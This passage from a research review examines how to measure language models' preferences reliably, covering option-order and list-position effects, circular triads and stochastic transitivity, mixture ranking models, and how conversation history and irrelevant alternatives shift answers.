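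Opus also had fairly clear preferences on the seven dilemmas where it wasn't locked, so its average across all 18 made it seem more neutral than it was. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked questions alongside any measure of how strongly a model leans.

### Do order effects express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that 50% is often the right result when a model picks the same letter in both orders. On their account, a model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" uses one letter as a placeholder. In the low-confidence pairs they examined, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging the two orders gives an even split, which they take to be the model's real attitude.

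In one of their examples, they ask GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive a car or a sum of money. The model chooses the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders when it is $10,000. At the intermediate sum of $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders, so the label determines its choice.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utility models to many language models' choices, with and without averaging over the two orders of the options. Averaging markedly improved predictions of held-out choices. They consider this strong evidence that the language models use order effects to indicate neutrality.

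The rival explanation is that the order of the options biases the model towards one answer, and this bias overrides any weaker preference. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but still answer "A" when "A" is the money. This explanation fits the car example equally well, since the preferences at $10,000 and $1,000 would be stronger than the bias. It also predicts that averaging improves the fit, because averaging cancels much of the bias whether or not the bias expresses indifference.

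Buchanan and Foster found that the effect of order depends on the options. They counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same place in both orders, using 1,260 pairs of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Same place picked in both orders |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The portfolios are equal on the fitted utility scale | 42% |

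Both explanations predict this increase. The last figure isn't higher partly because the models still had preferences within the "equal" pairs. After correction for position, the log-odds in these pairs averaged 1.8 in size, equivalent to an 86% preference for one option.

A stricter test offers the same portfolio under both labels. If position had a constant effect, the effect should be no larger here than when the portfolios differ. For Qwen3-14B, the average position term across differing portfolios was about 1.4. With identical portfolios, the model chose one label almost every time, which implies a gap in log-odds of more than 7. Most of the other open-weight models also had larger gaps with identical portfolios than with differing ones. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' idea that models treat ties differently, and a single constant δ is therefore only an approximation. For Qwen3-8B,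 the estimated term changed sign depending on which pairs the researchers sampled.

Other results are harder to explain as indifference. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article from after the summaries to before them, the share of pairs on which DeepSeek-V3.1's answer changed with the order of the summaries rose from 33% to 53%. The summaries were the same, so indifference could explain the rise only if the new layout made the model indifferent between the summaries in many more pairs. The model also almost never chose "equal" when the researchers offered that option.

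If a model is settled in its indifference, its average should stay near 50% after it reasons about the question. With reasoning enabled, Opus's share of locked dilemmas fell from 39% to 22% through the same interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share fell from 100% to 22% when the researchers changed the interface and enabled reasoning, and most of its averages moved well away from 50%. This suggests that its earlier answers didn't reflect settled indifference, although reasoning may also create new preferences. Won and colleagues don't treat the reasoned answers as the models' true values. Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce order effects, and the position term grew in four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

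A locked pair is good evidence that the preference is weak compared with the effect of position, but not that it is zero. Token probabilities can sometimes distinguish a weak preference from none. Suppose a model chooses A 99% of the time when A is first and 3% when A is second. The average is 51%, but the preference with the effect of position removed is about 64%. An indifferent model with the same bias towards the first option would choose A about 98% of the time when A is first and 2% when A is second. Twenty sampled answers in each order would rarely distinguish these two models.

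### Order effects in lists

In a list of 36 charities, a charity's rank could depend on where it appears among the 36. Lin and colleagues tested lists of 5 to 160 options with one correct answer, and found that models favoured early options more strongly as the list grew longer. When they inserted the right answer later in a long list, the model was less likely to switch to it from a wrong option it already favoured.

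Order seems to matter most among the leading options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), models picked one of 20 options, then chose again after the options were shuffled. When the answer changed, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three options in over 90% of cases. The researchers had identified the top three by having the model judge each option alone. For charities, shuffling would then often change which of a few favourites comes first but seldom bring a low-ranked charity to the top.

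Those experiments asked for a single choice. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, studied complete rankings. Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters ranked films or books for users whose past choices appeared in the prompt. The researchers shuffled each list 20 times and derived the rankings from token probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking. Any change between rankings therefore came from the order of the list. They measured these changes in three ways:

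- *Pairwise preference instability* covers each pair of items. The researchers divide the list into regions such as head, middle and tail, and calculate how often one item outranks the other for each combination of regions. The instability is the highest of these rates minus the lowest, averaged over all pairs.
- *Global preference inconsistency* is the share of pairwise results, across all shuffles, that contradict the single ranking that fits them best.
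- *Listwise output consistency* is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings from different shuffles.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with lists of 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant film in the top five.

| Method | Queries per list | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Kendall's tau | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 55.6% |
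| Three shuffles combined by Borda count | 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 54.8% |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 56.3% |
| Calibration | Up to 10, plus initial tests | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 59.2% |

With single rankings, a tau of 0.64 means that the model ordered about 55 of the 300 pairs differently between two shuffles of the same 25 films. In repeated selection, the model picks its top film, then picks again from the reshuffled remaining films until none are left. Calibration first measures how position affects the model's choices on test lists, then uses this to correct later answers.

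Calibration gave the best hit rate but the least consistent rankings. It also largely evened out *exposure*, the chance that a film from a given place in the prompt reaches the top five. Without correction, films in later places had an advantage, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. But exposure can be equal even when rankings are inconsistent. A method that ranked films at random would give every place the same chance, though its rankings would constantly contradict each other. As with a position-locked pair, individual answers can still depend on the order when the average looks unbiased.

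The instability figures probably exaggerate the effect of position. With twenty shuffles spread over nine combinations of regions, each combination gets only about two rankings, so the highest and lowest rates can differ greatly by chance. Kendall's tau doesn't have this problem, and all three measures put the four methods in the same order for every model and dataset. A researcher who has a model rank charities could therefore report tau alone, although the values may differ for larger models and for lists of bare names.

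### How many orders are enough?

A pair has only two orders, and researchers usually ask about each pair several times anyway, so they can test both orders without asking more questions. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5% of the time when the questions covered different orders, and 60.9% when the same number of questions repeated one order. They also report that telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the effect of order.

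Each pair should be presented equally often in both orders. Slama and colleagues presented each pair three times in one order and twice in the other, so a model that always picked the first name would appear to favour one entity by 60% to 40%. If the order used three times was chosen at random for each pair, these errors would partly cancel across an entity's 71 pairs, but asking four or six questions per pair, split evenly, would avoid them altogether.

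A list of 36 names can't be tested in every order, because there are about 3.7 × 10⁴¹ of them. A few random shuffles still leave some names with better places than others. Over five shuffles, a name's average place in the prompt typically differs from the middle of the list by four or five places.

Rotating the list one place at a time takes 36 queries and puts every name in every place once. But it doesn't balance the order within pairs. If A comes just before B in the original list, A comes before B in 35 of the 36 rotations. Asking about each random shuffle both forwards and backwards takes fewer queries, gives every name the same average place, and puts each name in a pair first equally often. Reversing a shuffle leaves the middle names in the middle, so the researcher still needs several shuffles.

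Researchers can also avoid long lists. In Lin and colleagues' tests with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when it chose first within small groups and then among the winners. Combining answers from several shuffles raised accuracy by about the same amount. Small groups still need shuffling, but a list of four has only 24 possible orders, so researchers can test them all.

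## What do circular preferences show?

If a language model picks charity A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking of the three charities fits all its answers. A single cycle may be due to chance in sampling. Many cycles would suggest that the language model has no single scale of attitudes to measure, although a statistical model would still assign a score to every charity.

### Counting circular triads

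A *circular triad* is a set of three entities whose pairwise results form a cycle. In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count these triads using only each entity's number of wins. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one entity beats the other two. An entity with *s* wins beats *s*(*s* − 1)/2 different pairs of rivals, so summing this over all entities gives the number of triads that aren't circular.

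Suppose five charities, A to E, win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. They form 10 triads. In each triad that isn't circular, one charity beats the other two, so counting the pairs of charities that each one beats gives 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 such triads and leaves two circular ones. The largest possible number of circular triads among *n* charities is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 when it is even, so for five charities it is 5. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the ratio of the actual number to the largest possible number, which here is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

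These win counts could come from a model that follows the order A, B, C, D, E in every comparison except one, where it picks E over B. That one answer creates both cycles (B, C, E and B, D, E). If the model had picked E over A instead, there would be three cycles, and if it had picked C over B instead, there would be none. The coefficient therefore depends on both how many answers break the order and how far apart the two entities are in it.

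In a short list, a coefficient of 0.6 is also only slightly above the average for random answers. The three answers in a triad can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so random answers produce cycles in 25% of triads on average. This gives an average coefficient of 0.5 with five entities and 0.09 with 30, so the same coefficient is stronger evidence of consistency in a longer list. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* that for long lists the coefficient is close to 1 minus four times the share of triads that are circular.

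### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

These counts treat each preference as all or nothing, but a model's preference is a probability. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. There are two common standards for how often it should then pick A over C:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires at least half the time.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.

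If the model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%, it meets the weak standard but not the strong one, which requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The order A, B, C still describes what it usually picks, but no equal-noise scale fits the three percentages. If it picks A over C only 40% of the time, it fails both standards. Its choices then form a *majority cycle*, and no order describes what it usually picks.

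A model can meet both standards and still give circular answers when a researcher asks each question only once. The table shows how often this happens if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Chance that three single answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 22.2% |
| 84% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

All three rows describe a respondent with a sound scale. A lower rate of cycles can therefore mean that a model has stronger preferences, even if they are no better organised.

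People sometimes have circular preferences too. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles had similar chances and the better chance when the difference was large, which made their preferences circular. A language model could do the same by choosing the more effective charity when the difference is obvious and the more famous one when it isn't. However, Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to make circular choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found human choices to be transitive once the statistical model allowed for varying answers.

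### How often language models contradict themselves

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triads from their 500 outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle. It fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest ones. They took this as evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences.

Studies of models as judges found higher rates of circular preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three other models' answers to the same instruction, and showed each pair in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 dataset of preferences between long answers, includes a similar test of newer judges. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should treat first.

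| Study | Models choosing | Options | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Largest models tested | Varied events and possessions | Below 1% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Households or patients | About 2% to 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to one instruction | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Long answers to one question | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
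| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to one instruction | 20.9% to 22.9% |

Part of the spread in these rates comes from differences between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of circular preferences was close to the 25% expected from coin flips, and the order of the answers affected its choices on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent on the same material.

Cycles are also more common when the options are similar. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were all similar. The low rate in Mazeika and colleagues' study is partly due to their list, which included options such as an asteroid strike and a free kayak that differ much more than two competent answers to the same question. A list of similar charities would probably produce more cycles than a list that mixes charities with tobacco companies.

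Order effects cause some of the cycles but not all. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles in which all three choices stayed the same after Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles. Letting it declare a tie increased both the number of cycles and its sensitivity to order. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no majority cycles among the 20 models it judged.

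Some studies also use a criterion under which a model fails if its preferences contain even one cycle. Wasson and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. Each set of descriptions covered seven principles, and each model judged 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the first token of the answer, so the results contained no sampling noise.

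The weak standard was met in 36 of the 60 sets. Each set has seven principles, which form 35 triads, and a single majority cycle among them makes the set fail. If each of the 24 failing sets had just one cycle, about 1% of all triads would be cycles. Coin flips would pass the test in about one set in 400, so a pass rate of 60% is evidence of considerable structure. GPT-5.2 passed in 10 of its 12 sets, and in six of those 10 it also made every choice with a probability of at least 90%. No other model did that in more than one set.

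Each set showed every pair in only one order, and an order effect can create a majority cycle by itself. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met the weak standard, and their rankings were very similar. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging, and for three of these models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. But averaging over both orders is also the usual way to remove order effects. Because they also averaged over six levels of severity, the result doesn't show whether averaging created the ranking or uncovered it. The fifth model, Llama 4, still had cycles in 11 of the 35 triads after averaging, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 0.21.

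### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A high coefficient of consistency doesn't mean the model would give the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues describe two extreme cases. In one, a respondent makes up a random order for each run and sticks to it, so it never produces a cycle, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run. In the other, a respondent repeats the same circular answers in every run, which produces many cycles but the same ranking each time.

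To see where real models fall, they ran each model twice on each dataset, each time on a random 40% of the pairs. They measured consistency within a run with Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient, and stability with Kendall's tau between the two runs' rankings. The table shows results for three of their four datasets, with consistency first and stability second.

| | Llama-3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
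|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| Homeless young people | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

On all four datasets, Llama was the most consistent model and Qwen the most stable, so a researcher who checked only consistency could choose a different model than one who checked only stability. But Qwen's lead in stability is clear only for families. For young people and emergency patients, the lead over the next model is less than 0.002, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs.

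Stability also depends on how many questions the researcher asks. In simulations with 30 items, tau between two runs rose from about 0.55 when each run covered 20% of the pairs to 1 when each covered all of them, while the coefficient stayed the same on average. Pokharel and colleagues therefore suggest comparing every pair in a small sample before running the full study. Thirty entities need 435 questions and form 4,060 triads, enough for a good estimate of the cycle rate. More questions will help if the rankings are unstable but there are few cycles, though they argue that more questions won't help if there are many. That is true of majority cycles, but repeating each question would remove many of the cycles that come from sampling weak preferences only once.

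They also found that the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, whereas in their simulated Bradley-Terry model it fell towards zero. They conclude that the models' errors don't have the structure that Bradley-Terry assumes, but the contrast isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the item sets grew in different ways. They drew the models' smaller sets at random from the full set, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full set, whatever process produced the answers. In the simulation, they added items at ever greater distances, so most triads became easy to order.

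### One noisy ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues tested more directly whether a single scale can explain a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks that each compared 50 items in every possible pair. In two tasks, which are matters of judgement, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on such dilemmas. In the other two tasks, which have correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

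The test looks for more violations of strong transitivity than a single noisy ordering would produce:

1. The researchers put the items in order of their average win rate.
2. For every three items in that order, they calculate how far the preference for the top item over the bottom one falls short of the strong standard. The average shortfall is the test statistic.
3. They estimate the choices that a single ordering would produce. This step assumes only that an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.
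4. They simulate 1,000 datasets from this estimate and check whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

It was larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The result held when they repeated the test separately for each prompt wording and presentation order, so mixing prompts can't be the whole explanation. But the size of the excess varied greatly. The median across prompt conditions was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

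Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several orderings, each internally consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed how a mix of consistent orderings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model follows each of these three orderings a third of the time.

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
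| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Every row is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, and each majority has two thirds of the answers. In elections, the orderings belong to different voters. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model might contain several orderings because it learned from text by millions of people with conflicting values.

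To recover the orderings, they fit a *mixture Bradley-Terry model*. For each question, the model draws ordering *k* with probability *w*ₖ. It then flips a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that ordering:

P(A over B) = Σ *w*ₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × π(A, *k*) / (π(A, *k*) + π(B, *k*))],

where π(A, *k*) is the strength of A in ordering *k*. The fit allows up to five orderings. The researchers summarise the result as an *effective number* of orderings, exp(−Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ), which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine, for example, split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of 2.6.

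| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

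Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. The largest human ordering protects children and pregnant women, and the next largest protects doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4 has a single ordering, which resembles the largest human one. But models also had several orderings of cities by population, which a difference in values can't explain. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver 3rd of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". Several orderings alone therefore don't show that a model holds several sets of values.

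A mixture has many more parameters than a single ordering, so it could fit better just because it is more flexible. To check this, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without the coin-flip term. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for populations and jokes, even though the fitted mixture had more than one ordering of the jokes for five of the seven models.

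### Could unequal noise explain the results?

Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with models in which every item is equally noisy. They state that all random utility models, in which each choice compares two noisy scores, satisfy strong transitivity. This holds if the noise has the same distribution for every item, but it needn't hold for the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used, where each item has its own variance.

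Suppose a model's impressions of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Its impressions of A and B hardly vary from one question to the next, but its impression of C varies greatly.

| Pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(7.07) | Almost 100% |
| B over C | Φ(1/√(0.1² + 3²)) = Φ(0.33) | 63% |
| A over C | Φ(2/√(0.1² + 3²)) = Φ(0.67) | 75% |

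The strong standard requires A to beat C almost 100% of the time, so 75% falls about 25 points short, even though there is only one ordering. A majority cycle is impossible here because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so majority preferences follow the order of the means.

Unequal noise could therefore account for much of the excess in Chawla and colleagues' test, which averages shortfalls of every kind. For example, a single ordering that gave Denver a very large variance would also predict that Denver wins some comparisons with much larger cities and loses some with much smaller ones. Unequal noise could also explain part of the mixture's success on held-out pairs. To find out, the researchers would have to include a single ordering with a separate variance for each item in the same model comparison.

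It can't explain majority cycles that persist as the number of answers grows. GPT-OSS, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. It also can't explain the 24 sets in which Wasson and colleagues found majority cycles, though order effects might. Chawla and colleagues don't report how many of their violations are majority cycles, so it isn't clear how often a second ordering is needed.

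Any single ordering can agree with at most two of the three answers in a cycle, so under any mixture of orderings the three probabilities add up to at most 200%. Condorcet's example reaches this limit. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total is 240%, and no mixture can produce it. Of the 60 sets of probabilities that Wasson and colleagues tested, only 13 passed the test for a mixture of orderings, while 36 passed the test for a single majority ranking. The mixture test is demanding because it depends on the exact probabilities. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has a clear ranking but fails the test. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of a mixture, with a new ordering drawn each time, so they cannot produce probabilities that fail the test either, though a scale fitted to such probabilities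 can still predict most choices.

Chawla and colleagues' own results contain a similar difficulty. Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 on half-lives each have an effective number of 1.0. Yet both violated strong transitivity more than a single equal-noise ordering allows, by a median of about 3 and 8 percentage points respectively. Something other than a mixture must explain those violations, possibly unequal noise.

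Pairwise answers also give little evidence of which orderings a model has. A model that follows A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each charity 50% of the time in every pair. So does a model that alternates between B, A, C and C, A, B, or one that answers at random. Because the data don't link answers about different pairs, the fit can separate these cases only through its assumptions about the shape of each ordering. In simulations where those assumptions held, it recovered up to four orderings well, but real answers may not fit them. The researchers also fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both presentation orders, so one of the orderings could be the model's response to a particular wording.

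If a model's cycles persist after all these checks, a single score per entity can't represent them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a method that gives each option several numbers and calculates preferences from all of them. This method can represent rock, paper and scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. It can predict the choices better than single scores can, but it doesn't produce a single ranking.

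### How rankings and ratings can hide a cycle

Because the format of a direct ranking rules out cycles, any conflict can show up only when the researcher asks for the ranking again.

Suppose a model returns Condorcet's three orderings in three fresh sessions. Each charity comes first once, second once and last once, so all three have a median rank of 2. A researcher who reports median ranks, as Slama and colleagues do, would see a three-way tie and might conclude that the model is indifferent. Counting how often each charity ranks above each of the others would reveal the cycle, since A is above B, B above C and C above A, each in two of the three rankings. The researcher could then calculate the coefficient of consistency as they would for pairwise choices.

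Repeated rankings also contain information that pairwise answers lack, because each ranking is a complete ordering. A model that alternates between A, B, C and C, B, A would return only those two lists, while one that answers at random would return all six possible lists. Repeated ranking would therefore be a better test than pairwise comparison of whether a model has several orderings, provided that the researcher shuffles the names in the prompt and checks that the different lists don't just follow the prompt's order.

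Averaged ratings can hide a cycle too. Suppose a model rates charity A as 2, 4 or 9, charity B as 1, 6 or 8, and charity C as 3, 5 or 7, each equally often. All three average 5. But if a researcher draws one rating at random for each charity, there is a 5 in 9 chance that A scores higher than B, and the same chance that B scores higher than C and that C scores higher than A.

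## Does it matter whether each question is asked in a fresh session?

A language model can give consistent answers without having a preference if it can read its earlier answers. If a researcher asks "A or B?" five times in one conversation, the model may pick A at random the first time and then repeat it four times. A model that picks at random in five fresh sessions will give the same answer in all five only one time in 16. Agreement across fresh sessions is much stronger evidence of a stable preference than agreement within one conversation.

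*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, offers three ways to present a set of questions. The model can answer each question in a new context, answer the questions one after another in the same conversation, or answer them all in one response. A direct ranking resembles the single-response version because the model assigns every rank in the same context.

| Format | What the model can read when it answers |
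|---|---|
| Rating in a fresh session | One name |
| Pairwise comparison in a fresh session | Two names |
| Pairwise comparison late in a conversation | Two names, plus all earlier questions and answers |
| Direct ranking in a fresh session | The whole list, plus the places already filled |

### How one answer affects the next

Earlier questions affect people's answers too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) recounts a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among respondents asked about each man first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When each man came second, 57% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

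Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this carry-over in 22 open-weight models. The study used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 entities, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", which gives 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about the same entity. For each pair, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to one question, then measured how likely the model was to answer "Yes" to the other. The two versions differed by a single token, so any difference in that likelihood must come from the inserted answer.

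The inserted answer changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a survey respondent, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely in only 12% of pairs. Some of the reversals in the other pairs make sense, since a model that has called chess a sport can consistently deny that it is mainly a hobby. But when Armstrong told the model to be a helpful assistant instead, the share rose from 12% to 81% on the same questions.

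*Alignment Revisited* recommends a fresh session for every prompt because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Armstrong's results also support using fresh sessions, but they show that earlier answers can push later ones in either direction. A researcher therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that later answers always move toward agreement with earlier ones. Armstrong inserted the earlier answers rather than letting the models produce them, and the effect may differ for answers that a model chose itself.

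### The same questionnaire with and without a history

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test. In one version the model answered each item separately, and in the other it could read all its earlier answers. The researchers ran each version three times while varying one feature of the test, such as the order of the answer options, and counted the items on which all three runs agreed.

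| Model | What varied between runs | Agreement, separate questions | Agreement, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of the options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wording of the instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Wording of the instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

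Giving the model a history of its answers usually raised agreement, as in the top three rows, but this is weak evidence of a stable attitude, because a model that copies its history heavily will look consistent whatever its first few answers were. Another experiment showed such copying. The researchers falsified the history so that the model appeared to have answered "neither accurate nor inaccurate" to every earlier item. The models normally chose this option only two or three times in 120. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

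These models are now old, and the effect of conversation history depends on the model. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to paraphrased questions with and without this history. It made answers steadier in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and more variable in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models may simply be better at matching their earlier answers.

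Tosato and colleagues also shuffled the order of the questions 250 times, keeping the conversation history and setting the temperature to zero. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters gave answers with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The order couldn't have had any effect in fresh sessions, because the model would have seen only one question at a time.

Asking every question in a single query causes the same problem. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a model answered a whole questionnaire at once on behalf of invented people. Between two runs, up to 14% of the answers to a question changed when the question order stayed the same, and up to 32% changed when the order was random. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that the order of questions about nearby and distant housing shifted the results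 of four open models. The shift for human respondents was close to zero, although the study didn't test whether the models were more sensitive than people.

Sandhan and colleagues instead want personality tests to include a conversation history. They call separate questioning a "Disney World test" because real users have conversations. This is a good reason to study how conversations change a model's attitudes. But few users ask a model 2,556 questions about pairs of charities in a row, so a history made of the researcher's own questions isn't realistic either. To measure the effect of conversation, a researcher could measure the prior in fresh sessions, then ask the same questions after a realistic chat.

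### When the other names are the context

A fresh session can't isolate the entities in a direct ranking, because the model reads the whole list before it writes the first name. The other names make no difference to the odds between A and B if Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959, holds. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It implies that removing charity C from a list shouldn't change how often A ranks above B, so a researcher can test it directly:

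1. Have the model rank the full list many times in fresh sessions, shuffling the names each time.
2. Remove one entity and have the model rank the remaining names the same number of times.
3. Delete the same entity from the full rankings, and calculate the rank correlation between the two orders.
4. Repeat step 1 and calculate the correlation between the two sets of full rankings, to find out how much the order changes by chance.

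If the two sets of full rankings correlate at 0.95 but the full and shortened lists correlate at only 0.80, the removed entity was affecting the order of the others. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a variant for models that judge written answers. The variant replaces C with D instead of removing C, then checks whether the order of A and B reverses. The list stays the same length, so a reversal can't be due to a change in length.

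Comparing pairwise choices with a full ranking is an extreme version of the removal test, because each pair is a list with all the other names removed. The correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 that Slama and colleagues found suggest that the other names didn't change their models' overall order much, though those names could still have reversed particular pairs.

Other experiments find clear violations of independence. One kind uses a *decoy*, an option that is worse in every respect than one of its rivals but not the other. For example, a shopper might choose between a cheap brand and a better but more expensive one. Adding a third brand that costs more than the expensive one and is no better tends to move people towards the expensive one, although it gives them no reason to change. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted this design for language models from a 1982 experiment on consumers. *Irrelevant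 Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models choosing between job candidates also moved towards the candidate that was better than the decoy. A decoy that was worse than both candidates made little difference.

Removing an answer that a model hardly ever gives can also change the odds between the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With all the options, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, or odds of 12 to 1. Without "not at all important", the figures might be 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1.

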